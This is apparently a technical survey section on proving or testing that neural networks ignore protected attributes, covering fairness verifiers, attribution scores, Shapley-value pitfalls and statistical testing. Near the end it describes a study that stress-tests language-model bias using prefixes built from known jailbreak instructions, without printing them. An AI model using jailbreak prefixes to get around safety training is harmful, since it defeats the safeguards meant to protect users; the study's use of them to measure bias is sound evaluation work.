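The income network AC-5 has the lowest certified share, 19.12%. The other 81% may include inputs for which sex doesn't affect the prediction, because FairQuant counts a whole region as undecided once it finds a counterexample there. The number of counterexamples, 71,012 for AC-5, is no better a measure of how much the network depends on sex, because FairQuant records at most one per region.

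FairQuant settled the whole domain only for the COMPAS networks, and that domain appears to be tiny. For all seven networks, the dependent share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625. For example, one network has 17 counterexamples and a dependent share of 2.72%, which is 17/625. This suggests that there were only 625 pairs of people to compare, so running the network 1,250 times would check them all. The result for the network with 10,000 hidden units therefore shows that FairQuant's bounds can handle a network of that size, but not that the tool could certify one on a domain too large to enumerate.

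### Complete proofs for smaller groups

In *DeepGemini*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues obtained complete certificates by checking only part of the domain. They trained 120 networks with 40 to 120 hidden units, half on Libra's balanced data and half on its biased data. For German Credit, they asked whether age matters for people who have a house, and for COMPAS, whether race matters for women under 25. They ran the two-copy check with the exact solver Marabou, which settled every case. The check took less than four minutes on average, even for the slowest set of networks.

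A network can receive a protected attribute and provably ignore it for an entire group of people, and training on balanced data makes this much more likely. Proofs certified 43 of the 60 networks trained on balanced data, but only six of the 60 trained on biased data. The proofs don't cover people outside the group, so a certified COMPAS network could still use race for men or for older women.

Xie and colleagues also compared DeepGemini with Libra on the full COMPAS domain, using networks with 50 to 250 hidden units and a 30-minute limit. On the same networks, DeepGemini certified an average of 51.48% of the domain and Libra 26.79%. The gap between tools was wider for BM-1, a marketing network, where Fairify certified 10% of the domain and FairQuant 94%. A certified share depends partly on the verifier and its time limit, so ranking two networks by certified shares from different tools is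 a mistake.

### Searches that start from individual records

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, searched for counterexamples one person at a time. Their tool, PyCT, varies only the protected attribute of a known input. It records which ReLUs are on, then uses a solver to look for a value of the attribute that would switch some of them on or off. If the solver finds one, PyCT runs the network with that value and checks whether the decision changes.

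With up to 1,500 starting inputs per network, PyCT found counterexamples in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify in its 30-minute runs. PyCT found them in five networks where Fairify had not, but found none in GC4, where Fairify had found two boxes with counterexamples. Neither tool found evidence that GC5 uses sex. The nine counterexamples that FairQuant found in GC5 concern age.

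These searches also show that a network can pass many random tests and still depend on a protected attribute. Huang and colleagues drew 100 random records from the data, changed the protected attribute at random, and repeated this for 100 rounds. In four of the marketing networks, changing age never changed a decision in these tests, but PyCT then found a counterexample for each network. They also examined three versions of an income network that had been retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias. Retraining lowered the share of random tests that changed the decision from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but counterexamples remained in all three versions.

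Huang and colleagues extended PyCT into PyFair, which searches over two copies of the network and can in principle prove that no counterexample exists. To test it on networks known to ignore age, they took the five German Credit networks and set every weight on age to zero. Within the 30-minute limit, PyFair proved independence for only two of them, which had nine and ten hidden units, and one of those proofs took 1,798 of the 1,800 seconds. The other three runs were inconclusive, although an auditor could have certified all five networks immediately by checking that the first-layer weights on age were zero.

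### How large the differences are

When two people's scores disprove a decision's independence from protected attributes, the scores may be close together, such as 0.49 and 0.51, or far apart, such as 0.05 and 0.95. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents HyFair, a tool for finding the worst cases. It fixes a person's unprotected features, tries every combination of protected ones, and sorts the resulting scores into bins 0.05 wide. The more bins the scores occupy, the more the prediction depends on protected attributes.

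For the income network AC2, HyFair found people whose scores fell into 19 of the 20 bins across the 90 combinations of protected attributes. For such a person, changing only protected attributes can move the predicted probability by more than 0.85, enough to turn a confident "no" into a confident "yes". These cases were rare, averaging about four among 2,245 counterexamples. In the marketing networks, a person's scores fell into at most nine bins.

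HyFair starts its search with a mixed-integer solver, which found violations in 18 of 20 networks. It found none in the marketing networks BM4 and BM7, and Akash and colleagues describe both as certified. That can't be right for BM7, because their comparison also includes violations that Fairify found in BM7 where the scores fell into an average of about five bins, which is impossible if scores never differ by more than 0.05. A solver that returns no counterexample within its time limit hasn't necessarily proved that none exists.

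*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes where violations occur. Its tool, Remi, compares many pairs of people and learns rules that separate pairs with equal decisions from pairs with different ones. One rule for a simulated hiring program picks out applicants with a middling college rank and 12 to 15 years of experience. A company can then block or correct automatic decisions for people who match a rule, without retraining the model. For neural networks, this removed between 40% and 70% of discriminatory decisions. The rules come from sampled pairs and aren't proofs, so they don't guarantee fair decisions for people who match none of them.

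### What the percentages mean

Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require its credit network to be independent of the protected attribute on more than 95% of the domain. How much this would protect real applicants depends on where they fall in that domain.

By default, Libra and FairQuant treat all inputs as equally likely. Kim and colleagues put the German Credit domain at over 435 trillion possible people, but the dataset contains only 1,000. The 0.19% of this domain that FairQuant left undecided for GC-5 includes more than 800 billion combinations of features, and every real applicant could be among them. So even with a certified share of 99.8%, age could still matter for most of the people who actually apply.

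FairQuant left about 13% of the domain undecided for the marketing network BM-4, although BM-4 was one of the four networks where changing age in random records never changed the decision.

Uniform weighting can also make common groups look rare. In Libra's analysis of Adult Census, white, single, blue-collar workers from the private sector make up 0.009% of the domain, or about one input in 11,000, but they would be more common in a real census.

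Many of the inputs these proofs cover describe people who are rare or impossible. One of the counterexamples in *Fairify* is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Adult Census also has a family relationship feature whose values include "husband" and "wife", so a two-copy check that changes only sex will compare a male husband with a female husband.

Excluding female husbands from the domain leaves no two married people who differ only in sex, so there are no pairs to compare. The same problem arises with age and date of birth. The method in *Fairness Invariants* changes "husband" to "wife" along with sex, which gives more realistic pairs. But this tests a different property, because the network might be responding to the relationship feature rather than to sex.

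The shares also don't reflect the size or direction of the effect. A region counts the same whether the attribute moves scores slightly across the threshold or reverses a confident decision, and regardless of which group benefits.

Urban and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both respond to the objection about weighting by pointing out that their methods can use other distributions. FairQuant's certified regions are boxes, so changing the distribution doesn't require new proofs. If the features were independent, the probability of a box would be the product of the probabilities of its ranges. A lender could also count how many past applicants fall into certified boxes.

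A realistic distribution is hard to find. A dataset of 1,000 people is far too small to estimate how 20 features vary together. Treating the features as independent removes the need for that estimate, but it again gives weight to female husbands and to 20-year-olds with 50 years of employment. Counting past applicants avoids both problems, but future applicants may differ from them.

Their other reply is to restrict the question to a group that matters. *Fairify* gives the example of salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week. If a verifier certifies such a group completely, the certified share is 100% however the group's members are distributed. The 43 networks that Xie and colleagues certified after training on balanced data have this stronger guarantee, but only for homeowners or for women under 25.

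## Sensitivity analysis and attribution scores

Most networks in use are too large for the proofs above, so people who want to know which features matter usually compute a score for each one. The score may be a derivative, a share of variance or a Shapley value, and software can calculate or estimate it for almost any model. A score of zero does not necessarily prove that the feature has no effect, but people sometimes read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial study that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to patients' survival.

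That inference is valid only if a zero proves independence. Conversely, if a measure is zero for every feature that a network ignores, any nonzero value proves that the network uses the feature. Many measures have only this second property, so they can show that a network uses a feature but not that it ignores one.

### Derivatives

The partial derivative of the score with respect to x_j is the rate at which the score changes as x_j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. If a network ignores x_j on a box, this derivative is zero everywhere inside the box.

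Conversely, if the derivative with respect to x_j is zero throughout the box, the network ignores x_j there. The scores of two inputs that differ only in x_j differ by the integral of the derivative along the line between them, which is zero. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but the kinks have zero volume and the score is continuous, so it is enough that the derivative is zero wherever it exists.

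Zeros at a sample of points prove much less. Take

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 10·ReLU(x2 − 0.9)

on the unit square. The derivative with respect to x2 is 0 while x2 is below 0.9, and 10 above that. Ten random points all land in the flat part 35% of the time. Yet raising x2 from 0.9 to 1 adds 1 to the score, as much as x1 can add over its whole range. If the kink is at 0.999 and the slope beyond it is 1,000, even 1,000 random points miss the steep part 37% of the time. Training methods that penalize the derivative at the training examples leave the same gap between those examples.

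The domain also has to be connected for a zero derivative to prove that the score ignores a feature. The score ReLU(x2 − 0.4) − ReLU(x2 − 0.6) is 0 up to x2 = 0.4 and 0.2 from x2 = 0.6 onwards. If x2 never falls between 0.4 and 0.6, the derivative is zero at every allowed input, but the score still depends on x2. For the same reason, the slopes at sex = 0 and sex = 1 don't determine whether the two values get different scores. Differentiating a decision instead of a score doesn't help either, because a decision's derivative is zero everywhere except where the decision jumps.

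Software can also return the wrong derivative at a kink. By the usual convention, it gives ReLU a slope of 0 at exactly 0. It therefore reports a slope of 0 for ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) at z = 0, although this function equals z and has a slope of 1. The opposite error occurs with the four-unit network from the section on weights,

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2),

which ignores x2 everywhere. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, the software reports a derivative of 1 with respect to x2. Zero is a common value for counts and for features that someone has centred on their mean, so an auditor should confirm a nonzero derivative by running the network on two inputs.

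### Shares of variance

Variance methods cover the whole domain at once. Suppose the features are random and independent of each other. The total index of x_j, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

T_j = E[Var(f | all features except x_j)] / Var(f).

T_j is the variance that x_j produces in the score when the other features are held fixed, averaged over those features and divided by the score's total variance, Var(f). Equivalently, it is half the average squared change in the score from redrawing x_j at random, divided by Var(f).

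In the example with the kink at 0.9, when both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, x1 contributes a variance of 0.083 and x2 contributes 0.031. The total index of x2 is therefore 27%, even though changing x2 has no effect on the score over 90% of x2's range.

Sobol's first-order index is a poor substitute for the total index, because it only measures how the average score changes with x_j. For the score (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5), the average is 0 whatever the value of x2, so the first-order index of x2 is 0 even though its total index is 100%.

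If a network ignores x_j, then T_j = 0. Conversely, if T_j = 0 and the features are independent, the score does not depend on x_j, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. If the features also have positive density throughout a box, a ReLU network's score does not depend on x_j anywhere in the box, because the score is continuous. A decision with T_j = 0 can still depend on x_j at inputs with probability zero, such as the applicants at exactly x2 = 0 in the first section.

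When features are dependent, a total index of zero does not prove that the network ignores a feature. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the score is x2. Fixing x1 also fixes x2, so no variance remains and T_2 = 0, even though the network uses only x2. An auditor can avoid this by sampling the features independently, but the samples will then include combinations that never occur in the real data.

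For features that are uniform between 0 and 1, derivatives give an upper bound on the total index:

T_j ≤ E[(∂f/∂x_j)²] / (π²·Var(f)).

This follows from Poincaré's inequality, by which the variance of a function of one such feature is at most its mean squared slope divided by π². Applying this to f as a function of x_j alone and then averaging over the other features gives the bound. If x_j has a range of length R instead, the right-hand side is multiplied by R².

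For the score x1 + x2, the bound on T_2 is 61% and the true value is 50%. For the score with the kink at 0.9, the mean squared derivative is 10 and the bound is 890%, which is useless because no total index exceeds 100%. The bound is this loose because a steep slope over a narrow range affects the mean squared derivative much more than the variance.

### From samples to a proof

People usually estimate both sides of this inequality from random inputs, but such an estimate can't prove that either side is zero. If the kink moves to 0.9999 and the slope rises to 10,000, x2 can still add 1 to the score, but a sample of 1,000 derivatives will contain only zeros about 90% of the time. The estimated bound is then 0, while the true bound is about 12,000 and the true index is 0.04%.

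Bounding the derivative over a whole region closes this gap. A verifier first finds the range of each ReLU's input in the region. The ReLU's slope is 0 if its input is always negative, 1 if it is always positive, and otherwise between 0 and 1. The verifier then combines these slopes with the weights, layer by layer, to get lower and upper bounds on the derivative.

In the example with the kink at 0.9, this gives a derivative of exactly 0 for all x2 below 0.9, which proves that the score does not depend on x2 on 90% of the square. Above 0.9 the derivative is 10, so x2 can change the score by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1. The bound based on column lengths in the section on weights is a coarser version of this one because it uses a single slope limit for all inputs.

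The regional bounds can also be used with the variance inequality to certify a limit on T_2, because they bound the mean squared derivative without sampling. Here that bound is 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 10² = 10. The certificate also requires a proven lower bound on Var(f), since an estimate could be too high. If the derivative is zero in every region, T_2 is zero for any nonzero variance.

This method needs only one copy of the network. For the running example, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), both units are on throughout the unit square, so the derivative with respect to x2 is 1 − 1 = 0. For the four-unit network, the verifier must again split on the ReLUs' states instead of halving the box, but there are only four cases, compared with 16 for two copies, and the derivative is exactly 0 in each.

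Similar proofs exist for ordinary programs. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for proving, command by command, that a program's outputs differ by at most a constant times the difference between chosen properties of its inputs. If the chosen property is the list of all inputs except age, two inputs that differ only in age have the same property, so the distance between their outputs must be zero. The rules cover assignments, tests and loops rather than neural networks, so they would be better suited to the code that prepares a network's inputs.

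### Shapley values and correlated features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a model, we reveal an applicant's features one at a time, in random order. At each step, we compute the expected score by averaging over the features not yet revealed. The Shapley value of x_j is the average amount by which revealing x_j changes the expected score. The features' Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. SHAP, the most popular software for this, approximates the values because an exact calculation for 20 features involves about a million subsets.

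There are two ways to average over the unknown features. The conditional version draws their values from people who share the known values, while the marginal version draws them from everyone. The two agree if the features are independent but can differ sharply if they are correlated.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with the model f = x1. Both features are 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the expected scores are:

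| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, learning x2 before x1 raises the expected score by 0.5, because x2 reveals x1. Learning x2 after x1 adds nothing. The Shapley value of x2 is therefore 0.25, the same as that of x1, although the model never reads x2. In the marginal version, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 0.5.

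Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right one. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the computer. Changing the number entered for x2 doesn't change the number entered for x1, however closely the two features are related in the world. The marginal version does run the model on impossible inputs such as (1, 0), but the claim that a network ignores an input on a box covers those inputs too, so this objection doesn't apply here. For that claim, only the marginal version gives every ignored feature a value of zero. A nonzero conditional value is not evidence that a network uses a feature, because the feature may only be correlated with one the network does use.

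Even the marginal value is sure to be zero for an ignored feature only if it is computed exactly. Software that estimates each expected score from a fresh random sample can give the feature a small nonzero value by chance.

### Features that matter but get zero

A marginal Shapley value of zero for one applicant doesn't prove that a model ignores the feature, even if the model is linear. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average value. If age has a weight of −0.01 per year and the average age is 45, the Shapley value for age is 0 for a 45-year-old and −0.2 for a 65-year-old. Janzing and colleagues regard zero as correct for an average value, because such a value doesn't explain why the applicant's score differs from the mean.

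In a nonlinear model, a feature can get an attribution score of zero because its effects cancel. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes classifiers with yes-or-no features in which this happens. Their *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the result to models with more than two outputs. In one of these models, the output is 3 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, the output is 0 if x2 = 0 and 4 if x2 = 1. All four inputs are equally likely.

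For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 2.5 with nothing known, 3 with x1 known, 3.5 with x2 known, and 3 with both known. Learning x1 raises the expected output by 0.5 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.5 if x2 is known, so x1's Shapley value is 0. But changing x1 from 1 to 0 changes the output from 3 to 4. x2 has a Shapley value of 0.5, although changing x2 alone does not change the output here.

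Huang and Marques-Silva count both values as errors, because they ask whether a feature matters for one particular prediction. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. For a claim about the whole domain, only the zero for x1 is misleading. The model uses x2, because when x1 = 0, the output rises from 0 to 4 as x2 increases.

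Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that the same problem arises in regression models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

If the features are independent, the Shapley values of x_j across all inputs, rather than at just one, show whether its total index is zero. In this case, f splits uniquely into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair and so on, where each non-constant term averages to zero over any one of its features. The Shapley value splits each term equally among its features, and the value of x_j is the sum of its shares. If this value is zero at almost every input, all the terms with x_j must vanish, so its total index is also zero. In the model with outputs 0, 4, 3 and 3, the Shapley value of x1 is −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), so the model uses x1.

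This argument fails when the features are correlated. Suppose again that x1 and x2 are always equal, so the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and let the outputs be:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 | 2 | 1 |

For both possible inputs, learning x2 first raises the marginal expectation by 0.5, and learning x2 second lowers the expectation by 0.5. These changes average to 0, so x2 has a Shapley value of 0 for every real applicant, and a chart of average importance would show no bar for it. Yet changing x2 alone changes the output by 1 for every applicant.

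### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values across the dataset increases a model's error. If the model ignores that feature, the predictions stay the same and the importance is exactly zero.

A model can depend on a feature whose permutation importance is zero, because permutation importance measures how much the feature contributes to accuracy. Suppose sex has no bearing on repayment, half of all borrowers repay, and a lender's model approves every man and refuses every woman. The model is right half the time, and still about half the time after sex is shuffled, so the permutation importance of sex is close to zero although sex determines every decision. Comparing the model's outputs before and after shuffling, instead of its errors, would reveal the dependence. When the features are independent, half the average squared change in output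 estimates the numerator of the total index.

When features are correlated, there is the same choice as for Shapley values, between shuffling a feature and redrawing it given all the others. Shuffling produces combinations that may never occur. Redrawing avoids them, but if x1 and x2 are always equal, the redrawn x2 is the same as before, so even a model that reads only x2 passes a test for ignoring x2.

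One recent measure deliberately has this property. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a feature carries about the model's output beyond what a few closely related features, its neighbours, provide. It divides this by the information that the feature and its neighbours carry together, to give a score from 0 to 1. A feature that its neighbours make completely redundant scores 0, whether or not the model reads it. A feature that the model ignores can also score above 0 if it is correlated with an input that the model reads and that isn't among the chosen neighbours.

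MCIR can still help someone decide which measurements to stop collecting. Sengupta and colleagues argue that different importance measures answer different questions, so disagreement between two versions of Shapley values doesn't mean Shapley values fail in general. They also cite work showing that someone can deliberately build a model that misleads attribution methods.

### Impossibility theorems

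Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can be uninformative about how a model behaves near a given input. A method is complete if the features' attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at that input and its average output over a comparison distribution, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative with respect to a feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The conditional Shapley value is not linear in this sense, because it can give x2 a nonzero value in the model f = x1.

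Suppose an auditor sees only the attribution of x_j and must decide whether the output is flat or changes as x_j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The auditor can use any decision rule, including a random one. By the theorem, the rule's lowest probability of correctly passing a flat model and its lowest probability of correctly flagging a changing one add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

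It has two conditions:

- The feature must be able to take values beyond the interval of width 2δ, and the baseline must give some probability to those values.
- The possible models must include ones that have the behaviour in question within the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The proof builds two models with the same attribution, one flat near the input and one changing there, by adjusting their behaviour far from the input. The earlier score, x1 + 10·ReLU(x2 − 0.9), shows why this is possible. The second term averages 0.05, so the Shapley value of x2 is −0.05 wherever x2 is below 0.9 and the score is flat in x2. At x2 = 0.905, where the slope is 10, the Shapley value is 0.

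Some attributions are still useful evidence. The theorem concerns behaviour within an interval that excludes part of the baseline, not behaviour on the whole domain. If the exact marginal Shapley value of x2 is −0.05, the network must use x2 somewhere among the inputs the calculation covers. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the plain derivative can reliably distinguish a nearly flat model from one that changes noticeably.

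The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks could behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could identify the features whose effects were in the top fifth. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain derivatives sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The test doesn't directly measure how well the methods recognize an effect of exactly zero.

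They recommend running the model many times. They calculate that for ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs have a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% caused by a 5% change in the features, and never produce a false alarm.

### Attempts to repair the values

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions for single features can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead. But a group's attribution can't show that the network ignores one forbidden feature unless it also shows that the network ignores the rest of the group.

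Others still score single features but change what the Shapley calculation averages. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) replaced the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, then calculated the Shapley values. They compared this with ordinary SHAP on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. But the modification turns every model into a yes-or-no classifier, and Huang and Marques-Silva had already found misleading values for some classifiers of that kind.

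A stronger repair from the same paper gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then computes Shapley values from these numbers. The result is the Shapley–Shubik index, which, like the Banzhaf index, measures voting power. In the model with outputs 0, 4, 3 and 3, fixing x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 3, but fixing x2 = 1 doesn't, so at (1, 1) x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score is 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant to the prediction.

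On a box of inputs, a network ignores x_j exactly when x_j is irrelevant to every prediction. If two inputs differ only in x_j and get different outputs, changing x_j alone changes the prediction, so x_j is relevant at both. Corrected Shapley values of 0 for x_j at every input would therefore prove that the network ignores x_j, which ordinary Shapley values at the inputs in a dataset can't do.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing these values is NP-hard even for a type of logical circuit whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes their tool nuSHAP, which approximates the values by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP also uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so a zero may just mean that the sample contained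 no counterexample.

In experiments by Létoffé and colleagues, nuSHAP and SHAP often disagreed about the five most important features. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers but 0.00 for handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement for the iris data. They also want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP.

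Other work studies whether attributions are stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a method's attributions move after small changes to the inputs, the model or the data, and reports widespread instability in SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Its stability index is 1/(1 + d), where d is the average movement. A method that gave every feature zero for every model would have a perfect index of 1, so the stability of a zero attribution adds no evidence that the model ignores the feature. Sengupta and colleagues note that the index isn't meant to measure correctness.

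## Tests that change the input and compare outputs

An auditor can also test for independence directly, on a model of any size and without seeing its weights. In the basic design, the auditor draws inputs at random, changes only the named feature in each one, and counts how often the output changes.

### What a clean test supports

Let p be the share of inputs for which changing the feature alters the output. The probability that n independent draws all miss those inputs is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, and it is smaller for any larger p. An auditor who sees no changes in 3,000 draws can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is

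1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million draws, and only testing every possible input can lower it to zero. The 95% describes the test rather than the model. It means that if p is above the limit, the test gives a clean result at most 5% of the time.

The limit holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. Suppose 0.05% of applicants are over 85. A random sample of 3,000 applicants has a 22% chance of including none of them, so a network that uses sex for everyone over 85 could pass. Four marketing networks passed every random test by Huang, Hong and Yu but still had counterexamples. For these networks, 10,000 trials without a failure put the affected share of records below about 0.03%.

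If a feature has more than two values, the result also depends on whether the auditor tries every value or draws one at random, as with the small network in the first section.

When k of the n outputs change, the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives limits on p. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer changes would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which k or more would occur with that probability. For 3 changes in 3,000 draws, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. With no changes in 3,000 draws, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.12%, or 0.10% if the auditor computes only an upper limit and allows it the full 5% error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these limits can jump as samples arrive. If draw 3,001 is the first to change the output, the one-sided upper limit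 rises from 0.10% to 0.16%.

### Testing more than once

These error rates apply to a single test planned in advance. Suppose a vendor trains 100 versions of a model, each with p = 0.1%, and submits one that passes 3,000 draws. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%, and the submitted version's clean record is very weak evidence. The same problem arises if an auditor keeps drawing new samples until one is clean, or repairs a model's failures and retests it on the same inputs, which are no longer a random sample of what the repaired model might get wrong.

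The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 100 versions, the permitted error per test is 0.05%, which raises the limit after 3,000 clean draws from 0.1% to 0.25%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines this correction with the exact binomial limit to choose among candidate prompts, which it creates from one set of data and tests on another.

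Auditors who check the results partway through need a further correction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for details that shift language models' decisions, and stop early when the evidence is strong. If t is the fraction of the data used so far, their threshold for significance is

2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where z is 1.96 for an overall error of 5%. A result needs a p-value below 0.00009 after a quarter of the data, below 0.006 after half, and below 0.05 at the end. (As written, the rule slightly exceeds the 5% target, because the last test uses the full 5% after earlier tests have already used some of it.)

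This correction reduces the chance of reporting an influence that doesn't exist. It also makes real influences harder to detect, so a feature that doesn't reach the threshold may still affect the output.

### Why directed search finds more

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose score x1 + 0.001·x2 is above 0.5, where x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 is sex, coded 0 or 1. Sex changes the decision only when x1 is between 0.499 and 0.5, so a test that changes the sex of 3,000 random applicants has a 5% chance of finding no changed decision. A directed search can start with one refused and one approved applicant of sex 0 and repeatedly test the midpoint between them, replacing whichever applicant got the same decision as the midpoint. After at most ten steps, the refused applicant's x1 is within 0.001 of the threshold, and changing that applicant's sex changes the decision.

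Search tools for neural networks do something similar with many features at once, often using derivatives to choose the next input. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) reports that its gradient-guided search generated about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs on tabular data as earlier methods in the same time. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes many tools as having two phases, a global search for first violations and a local search near them. The local phase helps because violations tend to be close together. In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), directed search found many more violations once it had a first one. Varied starting points also helped. In 600 tests, the tool found 45 violations when it took starting points from different clusters in turn, and 35 when it worked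 through the clusters one by one.

The success rate of a directed search doesn't estimate p, because the search doesn't draw its inputs at random. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports average success rates of 20.6% to 78.2% for the local searches of four tools. A search that stays near the decision boundary can succeed most of the time even if violations affect only one applicant in a thousand. For the same reason, a directed search that finds no violations puts no upper limit on p.

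### Pairs that could not exist

Changing one feature alone can produce impossible records, such as female husbands in the Adult Census dataset. An auditor can discard these records if the claim covers only realistic applicants. The auditor can instead change related features too, but that tests a different property. RULER, a tool described in *Fairness Testing*, also varies non-sensitive attributes, because a model may have no violations when only the sensitive attribute changes. The additional pairs it finds may reveal unfair treatment, but they don't disprove that the model ignores the sensitive attribute, since other attributes differ too.

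Text allows more odd combinations. Arcuschin and colleagues automatically generated loan applications, including one from a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. They used a language model to check whether each type of edit changed more than the intended detail, which removed 42% of the candidates. The model's ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so the check probably missed some flawed edits and removed some good ones.

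### When the feature is part of a prompt

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An applicant's name has no weight column of its own, because the same weights process every token. Independence therefore has to be a property of pairs of prompts. Let T(c, a) be the prompt that results from putting the detail a, such as a name, into the context c, such as a résumé with instructions. The model f ignores the detail for a set C of contexts and a set A of values if

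f(T(c, a)) = f(T(c, a′)) for every c in C and all a and a′ in A.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so f has to stand for the probabilities of the possible answers. A single changed answer doesn't prove that the change in input caused it. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time whatever the name, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. An auditor therefore has to compare the change in answers with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes answers much more stable, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) caution in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that it doesn't make them fully deterministic.

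### Certificates over distributions of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the exact binomial interval to language models. The method starts with a set of prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. It draws a random prefix, puts it in front of every prompt in the set, and uses a bias detector to compare the responses. It repeats this for 50 prefixes, then computes a 95% interval for the probability that the responses are unbiased.

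Some prefixes were random tokens, and others mixed instructions from known jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. For open models, the researchers also added noise to a jailbreak's internal representation. The table gives results for 250 sets of prompts about gender and professions. The last column shows the lower and upper limits, each averaged over the 250 certificates.

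| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Certified range with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92–100% |

With random tokens, the average range for every model in the table ran from 92% or 93% to 100%. That is about the best result the method can give with 50 samples, because a perfect record has a lower limit of 0.025^(1/50), or 93%. Even the best certificate therefore allows biased responses to up to 7% of prefixes. With 3,000 samples, the lower limit for a perfect record would be 99.9%.

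Each certificate covers one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. It describes average behaviour under that distribution, so some prefixes could still reliably produce biased responses. With 250 certificates at 95% confidence, about a dozen could be wrong by chance.

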